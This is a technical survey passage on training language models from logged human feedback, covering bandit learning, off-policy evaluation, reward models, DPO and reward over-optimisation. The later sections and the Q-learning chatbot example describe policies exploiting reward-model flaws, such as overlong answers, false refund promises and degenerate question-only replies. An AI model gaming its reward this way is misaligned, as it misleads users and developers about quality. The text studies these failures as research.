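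| Training on the logged translations | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 28.38 |
| Star ratings as rewards, with deterministic propensity matching | 28.19 |
| Random rewards, with the same method | 28.19 |
| Treating all the translations as correct | 34.47 |
| Treating only those with five stars as correct | 34.35 |
| Treating a random selection of the same size as correct | 34.16 |

The star ratings were no more useful than random numbers. The large gains in the lower rows came from imitating eBay's translation system, which could already translate titles, and selecting translations by rating made no significant difference. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles, their average scores did not correlate with the shoppers' scores. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that some shoppers were rating the product, its picture or the purchase. The experts also agreed poorly with each other,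 so the translations were hard to judge on a five-star scale.

Even with a doubly robust objective, training on the ratings raised the model's predicted rating by about 1.5 points without improving BLEU, because the reward model overestimated translations with serious faults.

Searches provided a better signal. Shoppers searched in Spanish and then clicked on a translated title, and the researchers rewarded translations for containing the search words. If a shopper searches for "candado" (lock), a title that uses "cerradura" for the same thing gets a lower reward. Training on 164,065 such clicks raised BLEU to 34.52, but imitating the same translations without rewards reached 34.39. The feedback had a larger effect on the share of search words that appeared in the title, which rose from 63.2% to 68.1%.

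Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, studied open conversation rather than single outputs. They put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 46,061 pairs of messages and replies, of which 45,179 remained after they filtered out profanities, invalid inputs and one-character messages. Users could vote on replies but seldom did, so the researchers also computed rewards from signs of enjoyment in the text, such as laughter and positive sentiment.

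Jaques and colleagues used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each possible next word. The method fails easily on a fixed log because the estimates can be arbitrarily wrong for words that the log doesn't cover, and the policy picks whichever word has the highest estimate. If the policy were live, users' responses would soon expose the error. A bot trained only on the log and rewarded for asking questions learned to produce almost nothing but questions, often ungrammatical ones. The researchers added a KL penalty that kept the policy close to an ordinary language model, and they took the lowest of several estimates for each word.

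Eighty new users rated the resulting bots on five seven-point scales. The bot with the KL penalty had a total score of 12.18, against 10.17 for the best existing offline method and 8.70 for plain Q-learning, but the chatbot without reinforcement learning scored 16.03. The trained bots drew more laughter and positive sentiment from users, which they were rewarded for, but also became more repetitive. Bots trained on a single reward did better. The best of them, which was rewarded for avoiding repetition, scored 15.48, still below the original chatbot.

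### Feedback in users' replies

Most chatbot users never press a rating button, but many write another message, which often shows whether the last response was good. Newer methods use a language model to extract this feedback from those messages.

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) combined this idea with repeated deployment. A person and a model saw the same ten abstract shapes in different orders, and the person described three to five of them for the model to select. Each game took several turns, and the person wrote comments such as "good" or "try again" along the way. After each round of about 330 games, an unmodified copy of the model, Idefics2 with eight billion parameters, labelled each move in the transcripts as a success or a failure based on the person's next message. The researchers then retrained the policy on all games so far and deployed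 it again.

Over six rounds, the share of games in which the model succeeded rose from 31% to 82%, compared with 100% for two human players. The original model, redeployed in the last round, succeeded in only 33% of games, so the players' growing experience does not explain the improvement. The whole study, including five other variants of the method, took 7,230 games, four weeks and $11,180 in payments to players.

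The most successful variant imitated the moves marked as successes and ignored the rest. Variants that also trained on failures did worse, although the REINFORCE version reduced the influence of failures with a small negative reward of −0.1 and an importance weight. A move marked as a failure rules out one of very many possible moves and gives little indication of the right one. These results agree with the theoretical case for giving successes more weight in old data.

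Each retraining used the entire log, so the policy learned from the earliest games again in every round. Chen and colleagues did not compare this with training on the latest round alone, so it is unknown how much the old games contributed. Each deployment also exposed the new policy's mistakes, as fresh responses do when training uses a replay buffer. The earlier trials used a single log, so they had no new data to correct such mistakes.

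Evidence from ordinary chatbots is more mixed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. They trained models on the content of users' complaints as well as on whether the reaction was good or bad. This improved results on MTBench, a set of short, human-written test questions, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex.

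*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that training on real conversations improves a model when success is measured for each user, using that user's earlier conversations to infer what they want. The training data were fixed, and the paper does not test its prediction that continually updating the model would bring larger gains.

A system can get more out of a user's reply by using it to write a better response. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) uses a language model to turn relevant complaints into instructions and revise the logged answer accordingly, ignoring small talk and new questions. The revised answer can serve as a training example, which a rejection alone cannot.

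*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a more direct method called self-distillation. Suppose a customer receives a long-winded answer that starts with "Certainly" and replies, "Just give me the steps." The model computes the probability of each word of its answer twice, once with this reply in its input and once without. If the probability of "Certainly" is 40% without the reply and 10% with it, training makes the word less likely in future answers to such questions. Each word gets its own correction, and nobody has to supply a reward. Training this way on WildChat conversations improved scores on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following without reducing other abilities.

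### OpenClaw-RL

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains such an agent while it is in use, from logs of only a few interactions. One server answers the user, a judge model reads the user's next message, and a separate process updates the policy after every 16 samples, so the user doesn't have to wait for training.

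The judge produces two signals, a reward and a hint. It votes several times on whether the last response was good (+1), bad (−1) or unclear (0), and the majority becomes the reward. If the user's message contains a correction, the judge also condenses it into a short hint. As in self-distillation, the model then compares its word probabilities with and without the hint. Every turn the judge rates gets a reward, while hints are rarer but more informative.

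A poor hint can change the probabilities drastically and destabilise training. Wang and colleagues therefore generate several hints and choose the one that changes the model's most likely words the least. They also cap the change in log-probability. The cap is 1 in the main experiment, so the fall in the probability of "Certainly" from 40% to 10%, a log-probability change of −1.39, would count as −1.

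They tested the system with three users simulated by a language model, all working on school mathematics. A student wanted answers that didn't look AI-generated, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table gives the average number of sessions before the four-billion-parameter policy met a user's preference three times in a row without a reminder:

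| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which stores notes and leaves the model unchanged | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, another memory system | 14.9 | 15.1 |

With a separate model for each user, training had almost no advantage over taking notes. The preferences were also very simple. Grading counted as detailed if it had at least 100 tokens, and comments counted as friendly if they contained phrases such as "well done!" No real users took part, and real users have vaguer preferences and change their minds.

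An earlier version of the work used a different measure. According to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*, training on scores and hints together raised the simulated student's personalisation score from 0.17 to 0.76 after eight steps, while either one alone reached only 0.25. Hints alone reached 0.72 after 16 steps.

A judge that misreads users would spoil either signal. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of when a small model improves from user feedback and when it gets worse, therefore splits the judging into two steps. The judge first decides whether the user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores the response only if it is. Sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort do not count as verdicts. This discards much of the log, but a company with plentiful conversations can spare some.

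### Testing a new policy on an old log

The same estimators can predict how a new policy would perform before any customer sees it, which is known as off-policy evaluation. Suppose the old policy gave answer A to a certain question 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time. Customers accepted A in 60% of cases and B in 90%, for an overall acceptance rate of 66%. A new policy gives A 30% of the time and B 70%. The importance weights are 0.375 for A and 3.5 for B, and the weighted average is

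$$0.8\times0.375\times0.6\;+\;0.2\times3.5\times0.9=0.81$$

The company estimates, without releasing the new policy, that its acceptance rate would be 81%. This estimate is less precise than one from a live test of the same size, because the 1,000 logged answers have an effective sample size of about 390.

*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to rankings, in which a person orders several responses by preference. It estimates how often the response that a new policy puts first would also be the person's favourite. The person's ranking doesn't depend on the order in which the old policy produced the responses, so the weights need to depend only on which responses appeared together, which makes them less extreme. In a synthetic test with seven possible responses per prompt, a doubly robust estimator with these weights had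 the smallest error.

Real language tasks are harder. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler also tried to predict the BLEU score of their fully tuned translation system from 10,000 sampled translations by the original one. On TED talks, the three estimators' predictions were too high by 4 to 8 points. On news, the errors were −7.8, +6.6 and +1.0. The two systems differed by less than 3 points on both test sets, so most estimates were too inaccurate to detect the improvement.

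*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) shows that an estimate can depend on very few cases. It evaluated treatment policies on the records of 500 patients whom doctors had already treated. For an unmodified language model, the effective sample size was 2.1, and a single patient accounted for 63% of the total weight. The records could therefore hardly be used to test that model's policy, and releasing an untested policy would be especially dangerous in medicine.

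The weights stay moderate when the policy chooses among only a few options. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluated a health coach's choice of tool and style at each turn and ignored the exact wording. At most 0.29% of the weights exceeded the cap of 50. The pilot had just 23 sessions, and its estimates apply to single turns, not to the long-term effects of coaching.

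*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that even a large effective sample size can mislead. Suppose the old policy gave answers A and B equally often, and the new one gives each 25% of the time and a new answer, C, the other 50%. The weights for A and B are both 0.5, so the effective sample size equals the number of logged answers, but the log contains no information about half of what customers would see. The average weight of 0.5 instead of 1 is a warning sign, which self-normalisation removes by rescaling the weights to average 1.

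A company that can run the new policy privately does not have to rely on reweighting. *Causal Judge Evaluation* notes that generating text costs little compared with expert judgement. The new policy can answer the logged prompts, and an AI judge calibrated against a limited number of human labels can score the answers. This approach does not need propensities, and neither does *OTROPE* (2026), another method for evaluating language models from old feedback. The calibration may not hold for the new policy's answers, so *Causal Judge Evaluation* includes a test of whether the judge's scores are still right on average.

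## Reward models trained on stored judgements

Most reuse of human judgements in RLHF happens through reward models. Because a reward model can score any response, the policy can keep training on its own latest output without new human judgements. The doubly robust objective used a reward model to supplement logged rewards, but in most RLHF the reward model supplies all the rewards.

OpenAI described its use of this method for InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, or at least 132,000 responses in total. During reinforcement learning, each policy then wrote 256,000 new responses, about eight per prompt, and the reward model scored them all. For any one policy, the reward model therefore scored at most about twice as many responses as the labellers had ranked.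 The larger benefit was that it could score the policy's current responses immediately. OpenAI also used the same reward model, and therefore the same rankings, for policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

### Fitting the model

Developers usually start from a language model and replace the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, the predicted reward r̂(x, y). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision-making models, gives sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

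If people gave ratings, fitting the model is ordinary regression. Training minimises the mean squared error

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,y_i)\big)^2$$

For the company's clicks, the best prediction for an answer that 70% of customers would accept is 0.7.

If people chose between two responses, there is no number to predict. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

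$$P(y_w\succ y_l)=\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. The probability P is 50% when their scores are equal, 73% when y_w scores 1 higher, and 88% when it scores 2 higher. Training minimises the average of −log P over the stored pairs. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

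Only the differences between scores for the same prompt matter, because people compare responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score, or to every score for one prompt, therefore changes nothing. A score of 3 on one question and 2 on another doesn't mean that the first answer is better. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward scores so that answers written by the labellers averaged zero.

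To illustrate one training step, suppose a reward model's two inputs are an answer's length in hundreds of words and whether the answer addresses the question (1 or 0). The score is a weighted sum of the two, and both weights start at 0.5. An annotator prefers a 100-word answer that addresses the question to a 300-word answer that does not. The model scores them 1.0 and 1.5, so it gives the annotator's choice a probability of σ(−0.5), or 38%.

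A gradient step adds the following to the weights:

$$\eta\,\big(1-P\big)\,\big(f_w-f_l\big)=0.1\times0.62\times(-2,\;1)=(-0.124,\;0.062)$$

The step size η is 0.1, and f_w and f_l are the inputs for the two answers. The new weights are about 0.376 for length and 0.562 for addressing the question. The scores become 0.94 and 1.13, and the probability of the annotator's choice rises to 45%.

The step also changes the scores of answers that nobody has judged, so one judgement can guide the policy on many new responses. A 400-word answer that misses the question falls from 2.0 to 1.5, but one that addresses the question also falls, from 2.5 to about 2.1. If the annotator didn't mind the length, the model has wrongly learned to penalise it, even though the judgement was correct.

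The factor 1 − P determines how strongly each pair affects the model. It is 0.5 when the two scores are equal, 0.02 when the preferred response leads by 4, and 0.98 when it trails by 4. The factor is therefore largest for pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order to the stored judgement, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes it as largest for near-ties. Some of these pairs were judged wrongly, and they keep a high weight on every pass until the model has learned the mistake.

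### An early test with human ratings

Star ratings from eBay shoppers had been no more useful for training than random numbers. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested whether more careful judgements would be more useful, and whether people should rate single outputs or choose the better of two.

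Two systems, one general and one adapted to TED talks, each translated the same 400 German sentences from TED talks into English. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen others chose the better translation in each pair or stated no preference. Some items appeared twice to measure how consistent each person was.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance:

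| Judgements included | Five-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| All, with each rater's scores standardised | 0.28 | Not applicable |
| Only those from the most self-consistent raters | 0.51 (8 of 16 raters) | 0.39 (5 of 14 raters) |
| Only those on the least disputed translations | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Standardising ratings puts strict and generous raters on the same scale, which is impossible with choices between pairs. In their 2020 overview, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence cite reliability scores of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for pairwise choices as evidence that ratings are more reliable. But this advantage depends on discarding at least half the raters. When all raters were included and ratings were not standardised, the two kinds of judgement were about equally reliable. When disputed translations were dropped, pairwise choices were slightly more reliable.

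Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler then fitted one reward model to the average standardised ratings and another to the pairwise choices. Since 800 translations were too few to train a neural network, they added 90,000 translations of other texts, with simulated rewards based on similarity to a human translation. Each training batch came from this extra data with 80% probability.

Both reward models' predictions correlated only weakly with the number of edits needed to make a translation match a human one. On 1,314 new translations, the rank correlation was −0.22 for the model trained on ratings and −0.13 for the one trained on pairs, where −1 would be perfect.

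Even so, both models improved the general translation system. During training, the system wrote five translations of each sentence, and the reward model scored them. The researchers made the sampling less random than usual so that the translations would stay close to the kind the reward model knew. They ran everything twice, once with human judgements and once with simulated ones:

| Source of the reward | BLEU, human judgements | BLEU, simulated judgements |
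|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| The 800 logged translations, used directly | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on pairs | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| Simulated reward for every new translation | Not tested | 32.5 |

Training with human ratings through a reward model produced a gain of 1.1 points, compared with 0.5 points for training on the ratings directly. Some of the difference may be due to the 90,000 extra examples, which direct training did not use. The main results include no reward model trained on the extra examples alone, so they do not show how much the human ratings contributed.

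The main limit was how few translations of TED talks the reward model had seen, as a reliable reward for every new translation gained 5.5 points. Noise in the human judgements mattered less, because they worked almost as well as simulated ones. Kreutzer and colleagues describe the result as learning from 800 translations, but several people judged each one, so the number of human judgements was much larger.

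Filtering out inconsistent raters raised agreement considerably but did not improve the final translations, which again scored 28.1, perhaps because averaging over all sixteen raters had already removed much of the noise. A company with only one click per answer cannot average out the noise, so its clicks would probably be harder to learn from.

### How many passes the judgements allow

A reward model can train repeatedly on stored judgements without the mismatch that affects policy gradients, because a person's preference between two fixed responses doesn't depend on the current policy. But repeated passes can cause the model to memorise individual judgements and become worse at predicting new ones.

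OpenAI found that InstructGPT's reward model could overfit within a single pass over the data. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, and each response appears in eight of them. When OpenAI shuffled all the comparisons together, the model trained on the same response up to eight times in one pass. OpenAI solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together in one update. The model then no longer overfit in one pass, but further passes quickly made its predictions worse on held-out comparisons. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

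InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. A reward model that predicted every training comparison correctly would therefore have to learn their inconsistencies as well as their shared preferences.

Overfitting remains a problem with newer models. Cohere's report on its language model, *Command A* (2025), describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when its reward model was trained on the same data a second time. Cohere instead made one pass over about four million lower-quality examples, relabelled by other reward models, and then trained on 350,000 better ones.

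Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured a milder decline with real human preferences. They trained one-billion-parameter reward models on two conversation datasets, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and COMMUNITY (137,000 pairs). Accuracy on held-out pairs was highest after one pass, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for COMMUNITY, and fell to 63% and 69% after three passes.

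The researchers trained 25 models on different subsets of each dataset to find out what the models had memorised. Each pair was in the training data of 20 models and missing from that of the other five. If the 20 predicted the person's choice much more confidently than the five did, the 20 had memorised that pair.

The models mostly memorised pairs where the person had a clear preference, rather than difficult exceptions, which could be useful to memorise. The loss encourages this because it keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, even when the model already ranks the pair correctly. Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the models picked up accidents of data collection. PRISM contains responses from 21 chatbots, and the reward models learned to favour the style of some chatbots. In COMMUNITY, they memorised the choices of people who had joined in a second round of recruitment.

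On new pairs, the models relied too much on simple cues such as length, as in the two-input example. They could predict a preference for a short answer if they had memorised that pair, but often failed on similar new pairs. Testing on held-out pairs from the same dataset can miss such shortcuts, so Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on groups of users or chatbots absent from the training data.

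A reward model can still perform well after a second pass over its training data. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which presents a test for reward models, compares 120 of them trained for one, two or three passes. Eight of the 18 models that scored highest for their combination of starting model and data had been trained for two passes. Several models trained for more than one pass also worked well in PPO. Much of the training data consisted of GPT-4o's judgements, which may be more consistent than those of many different people. The researchers also chose the 18 models by their scores on the test itself, so the result does not show how much a second pass helps on average.

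The right number of training passes may also depend on the type of reward model. *RLBFF* (2025) limited Bradley–Terry models to one pass because of overfitting, but trained reward models that write out their verdicts for three passes. A company can start with one pass and keep a second only if it improves predictions of judgements by people whose data was not used in training.

### Training the policy directly on stored pairs

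Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the stored pairs, without a separate reward model. It needs no new judgements or responses. Online DPO, the method that was most robust to stale summaries, applies the same loss to pairs of responses that the policy has just generated.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation. It starts from the usual objective of maximising reward with a KL penalty, whose best policy is

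$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. Replacing π* with the policy in training gives the DPO loss:

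$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The policy thus acts as its own reward model, and a response's reward is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every reward is zero. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. The difference between their rewards is 0.1 × ln 4 ≈ 0.14, which raises the predicted probability of the person's choice from 50% to only 53%.

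To reach 90%, the ratio between the two responses' probabilities must grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. If both responses are 200 tokens long, it is enough for each token of the preferred response to become 5.6% more probable and each token of the rejected one 5.3% less probable.

The DPO loss is an average over stored pairs rather than over the current policy's responses, so repeated epochs need no importance weights. They still cause overfitting. If a pair has only one judgement, its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards widens, so training never reaches a minimum. If three of four people prefer the same response, the loss is lowest at a finite gap of ln 3, or about 1.1.

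The useful number of passes varies. *LLMAdBench* (2026) describes training an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 23,530 comparisons to predict people's preferences between responses with advertising. Accuracy rose from 40.3% to 47.9% after one pass and 49.5% after two, then stayed between 50% and 51% through the fifth. In a second test condition, the second pass raised accuracy from 46.6% to 54.4%. A second pass can also reduce accuracy, even when the judgements come from an AI. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), a second pass over AI-judged pairs lowered a smaller model's accuracy from 71.2% to 68.4%.

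Recent language models have used few passes. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) reports two, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports one pass over 150,000 to 260,000 pairs for each of three models. When Olmo 3's developers varied the learning rate and the number of pairs, performance improved up to a point that depended on the task and then declined, so training can go too far even within a single pass.

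DPO also has limitations that a separate reward model avoids. It needs pairs of responses, as *GIFT* (2025) points out, so the company in the running example could not use its clicks on single answers, whereas a reward model trained by regression could. Ordinary DPO also generates no responses during training, so it doesn't show how people would receive the policy's new ones. A reward model can estimate this, although its errors may grow as the policy moves away from the responses people judged.

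Another problem is that the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability. Suppose training halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts that of the rejected one to a tenth. Scaled by β = 0.1, the difference is 0.16, which gives a lower loss than the 0.14 from doubling one and halving the other. Yet both judged answers have become less likely, and the lost probability has gone to answers that may never have been judged. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this effect, called likelihood displacement, as common in practice. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also reports it on test prompts, and gives close similarity between the preferred and rejected responses as an important cause.

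The reward model implicit in a DPO-trained policy is also often less accurate on new data than a separate one, according to *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). This difference in accuracy doesn't settle which method produces the better policy. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) cites two studies from 2024 in which carefully tuned PPO outperformed DPO.

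*RewardBench 2* includes a more recent comparison, using an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The model's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before preference training and 60.3 after DPO. The researchers also trained it by PPO with 17 reward models. With most of the reasonably accurate reward models, it scored about the same as with DPO, and with the best it scored higher. The comparison favours PPO somewhat, because the researchers reported the best checkpoint from several settings.

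PPO did much worse when the reward model came from a different model family than the policy, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. In these cases, some of the reward models with the highest test scores gave the policy little or no improvement. A company that stores its judgements, rather than only the finished reward model, can fit a new reward model for each new family of policies.

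## How a fixed reward model fails as the policy changes

One set of stored judgements can support only a limited amount of policy training because of over-optimisation, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while true quality falls.

### How selection finds the errors

Over-optimisation develops in three steps:

1. People judge responses from an earlier policy, and the reward model learns to score responses of that kind.
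2. Training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The policy begins to write responses that were rare or absent among the judged ones, where the reward model makes larger errors.
3. Responses that the reward model overrates are more likely to get the highest scores, so training favours them.

The third step happens even if the reward model is right on average. Suppose the company's assistant writes n equally good answers to a question, and the company shows the customer the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n sampling, which uses a reward model without training the policy. If the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring of 10 answers is overrated by 1.54 on average, and the top-scoring of 1,000 by 3.24.

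The customer loses nothing here, because every answer is equally good. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers scores 4.58 above average, and half of that lead, 2.29, reflects higher quality. The score exaggerates the improvement, but choosing from more answers still helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, proved that if quality and noise are independent and both normal, true quality always rises with the score, so noise of this kind cannot explain a decline in quality.

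True quality declines only if the reward model's errors are especially large among the responses that get selected. Suppose one answer in 1,000 confidently promises a refund that the company doesn't offer. Its true quality is −2, but the reward model scores it above all other answers. A set of 1,000 judged pairs would contain about two such answers, too few for the reward model to learn much about the flaw.

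| Answers compared | Overrating of the winner if all are equally good | Winner's true quality with random errors only | Winner's true quality with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | −0.42 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | −2.00 |

In the last column, quality rises and then collapses, because a larger set of answers is more likely to include a flawed one. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it keeps raising the probability of whatever scores highest. Gao and colleagues give answer length as a realistic example. If longer answers were always better among the judged responses, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

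### Measuring the decline with a simulated judge

Tracing these curves with human judges would be very expensive, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model, InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model. They trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for up to 90,000 pairs of responses, and optimised a policy against each one. Noukhovitch and colleagues later also used a gold model in place of human judges to study stale summaries.

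They expressed distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. With true reward set to zero at the start, these formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

In both formulas, a describes the initial improvement and b the later decline, and their values depend on the method and the reward model. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

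Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the policy could move further before true reward fell. With the same reward model, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy didn't over-optimise sooner. It did start out better and gain less.

More judgements also raised true reward and reduced over-optimisation, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted preferences little better than chance. Making four passes over the same judgements instead of one left true reward unchanged, while one pass over four times as many judgements improved it substantially.

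Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of judgements. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one by treating optimisation as a choice among normally distributed rewards based on comparisons. The largest possible gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01, K can be about 5.3 with 10,000 comparisons and about 9.9 with a million. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons therefore raises the maximum gain by only 37%.

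In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied between 600 and 300,000 verdicts. The best true reward followed the square root of ln M closely (R² = 0.992), but ln M itself fitted almost as well (0.990), so the data support slow growth more strongly than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the values of K also don't carry over directly to PPO.

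### Training directly on pairs

DPO can over-optimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, which apply different losses to the same kind of pairs. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

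Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well. When the KL constraint was loose, performance often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. IPO was the least prone to this decline, and the smallest policy was the most prone.

These methods also give developers little warning. For DPO and SLiC, a policy's win rate was almost unrelated to how accurately its implicit rewards ranked pairs.

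Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with an example of three responses, A, B and C. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C. If the reference model gives each response a third of the probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally probable, so a policy that gives A and B 50% each has the same loss as one that gives them 0.1% each and C 99.8%. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning would distinguish the two policies, because it averages over the policy's own responses. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.41 for the first policy and 1.08 for the second.

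The researchers also trained a small network on a single pair of sequences. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data, so the effect isn't specific to large language models.

### The KL penalty

The KL penalty restricts good changes to the policy as well as bad ones. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty worked like stopping training early. The policy stopped changing sooner, but its true reward at a given KL divergence was no higher. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

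A penalty strong enough to prevent the decline can also limit how much the true reward improves. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) made a quarter of the simulated judgements wrong to approximate disagreement between people. With a single reward model, PPO needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to avoid over-optimisation, and the policy ended with a considerably lower true reward than it did under methods that let it change more.

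### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same judgements. If the models' errors differ, their disagreement can reveal responses with unreliable scores. Like the KL penalty, an ensemble needs no new judgements, but several models must score each response.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial values of the output layer and the order of the data. They compared three ways to combine the scores. Suppose all five models give answer A a score of 2, while four give answer B a score of 4 and the fifth gives it −3:

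| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2.6 |
| Lowest score | 2 | −3 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2 | −1.32 |

The mean favours B, and the two cautious rules favour A. In best-of-n sampling with noisy judgements, the policy still over-optimised with the mean, but not with either cautious rule. The ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 75% over the average single model. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty coefficient of 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, and it did not noticeably reduce performance.

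Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these rules are cases or approximations of one formula:

$$\tilde r=-\tau\ln\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{-r_i/\tau}\Big)$$

Here r₁ to r_k are the scores from the k models. Lowering τ makes the result more cautious, moving it from the mean score when τ is very large to the lowest score when τ is close to zero. At τ = 1, answer B scores −1.39, close to the −1.32 from subtracting half the variance from the mean. The variance rule is an approximation that assumes normally distributed scores. With only five models, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%, so the amount subtracted is uncertain.

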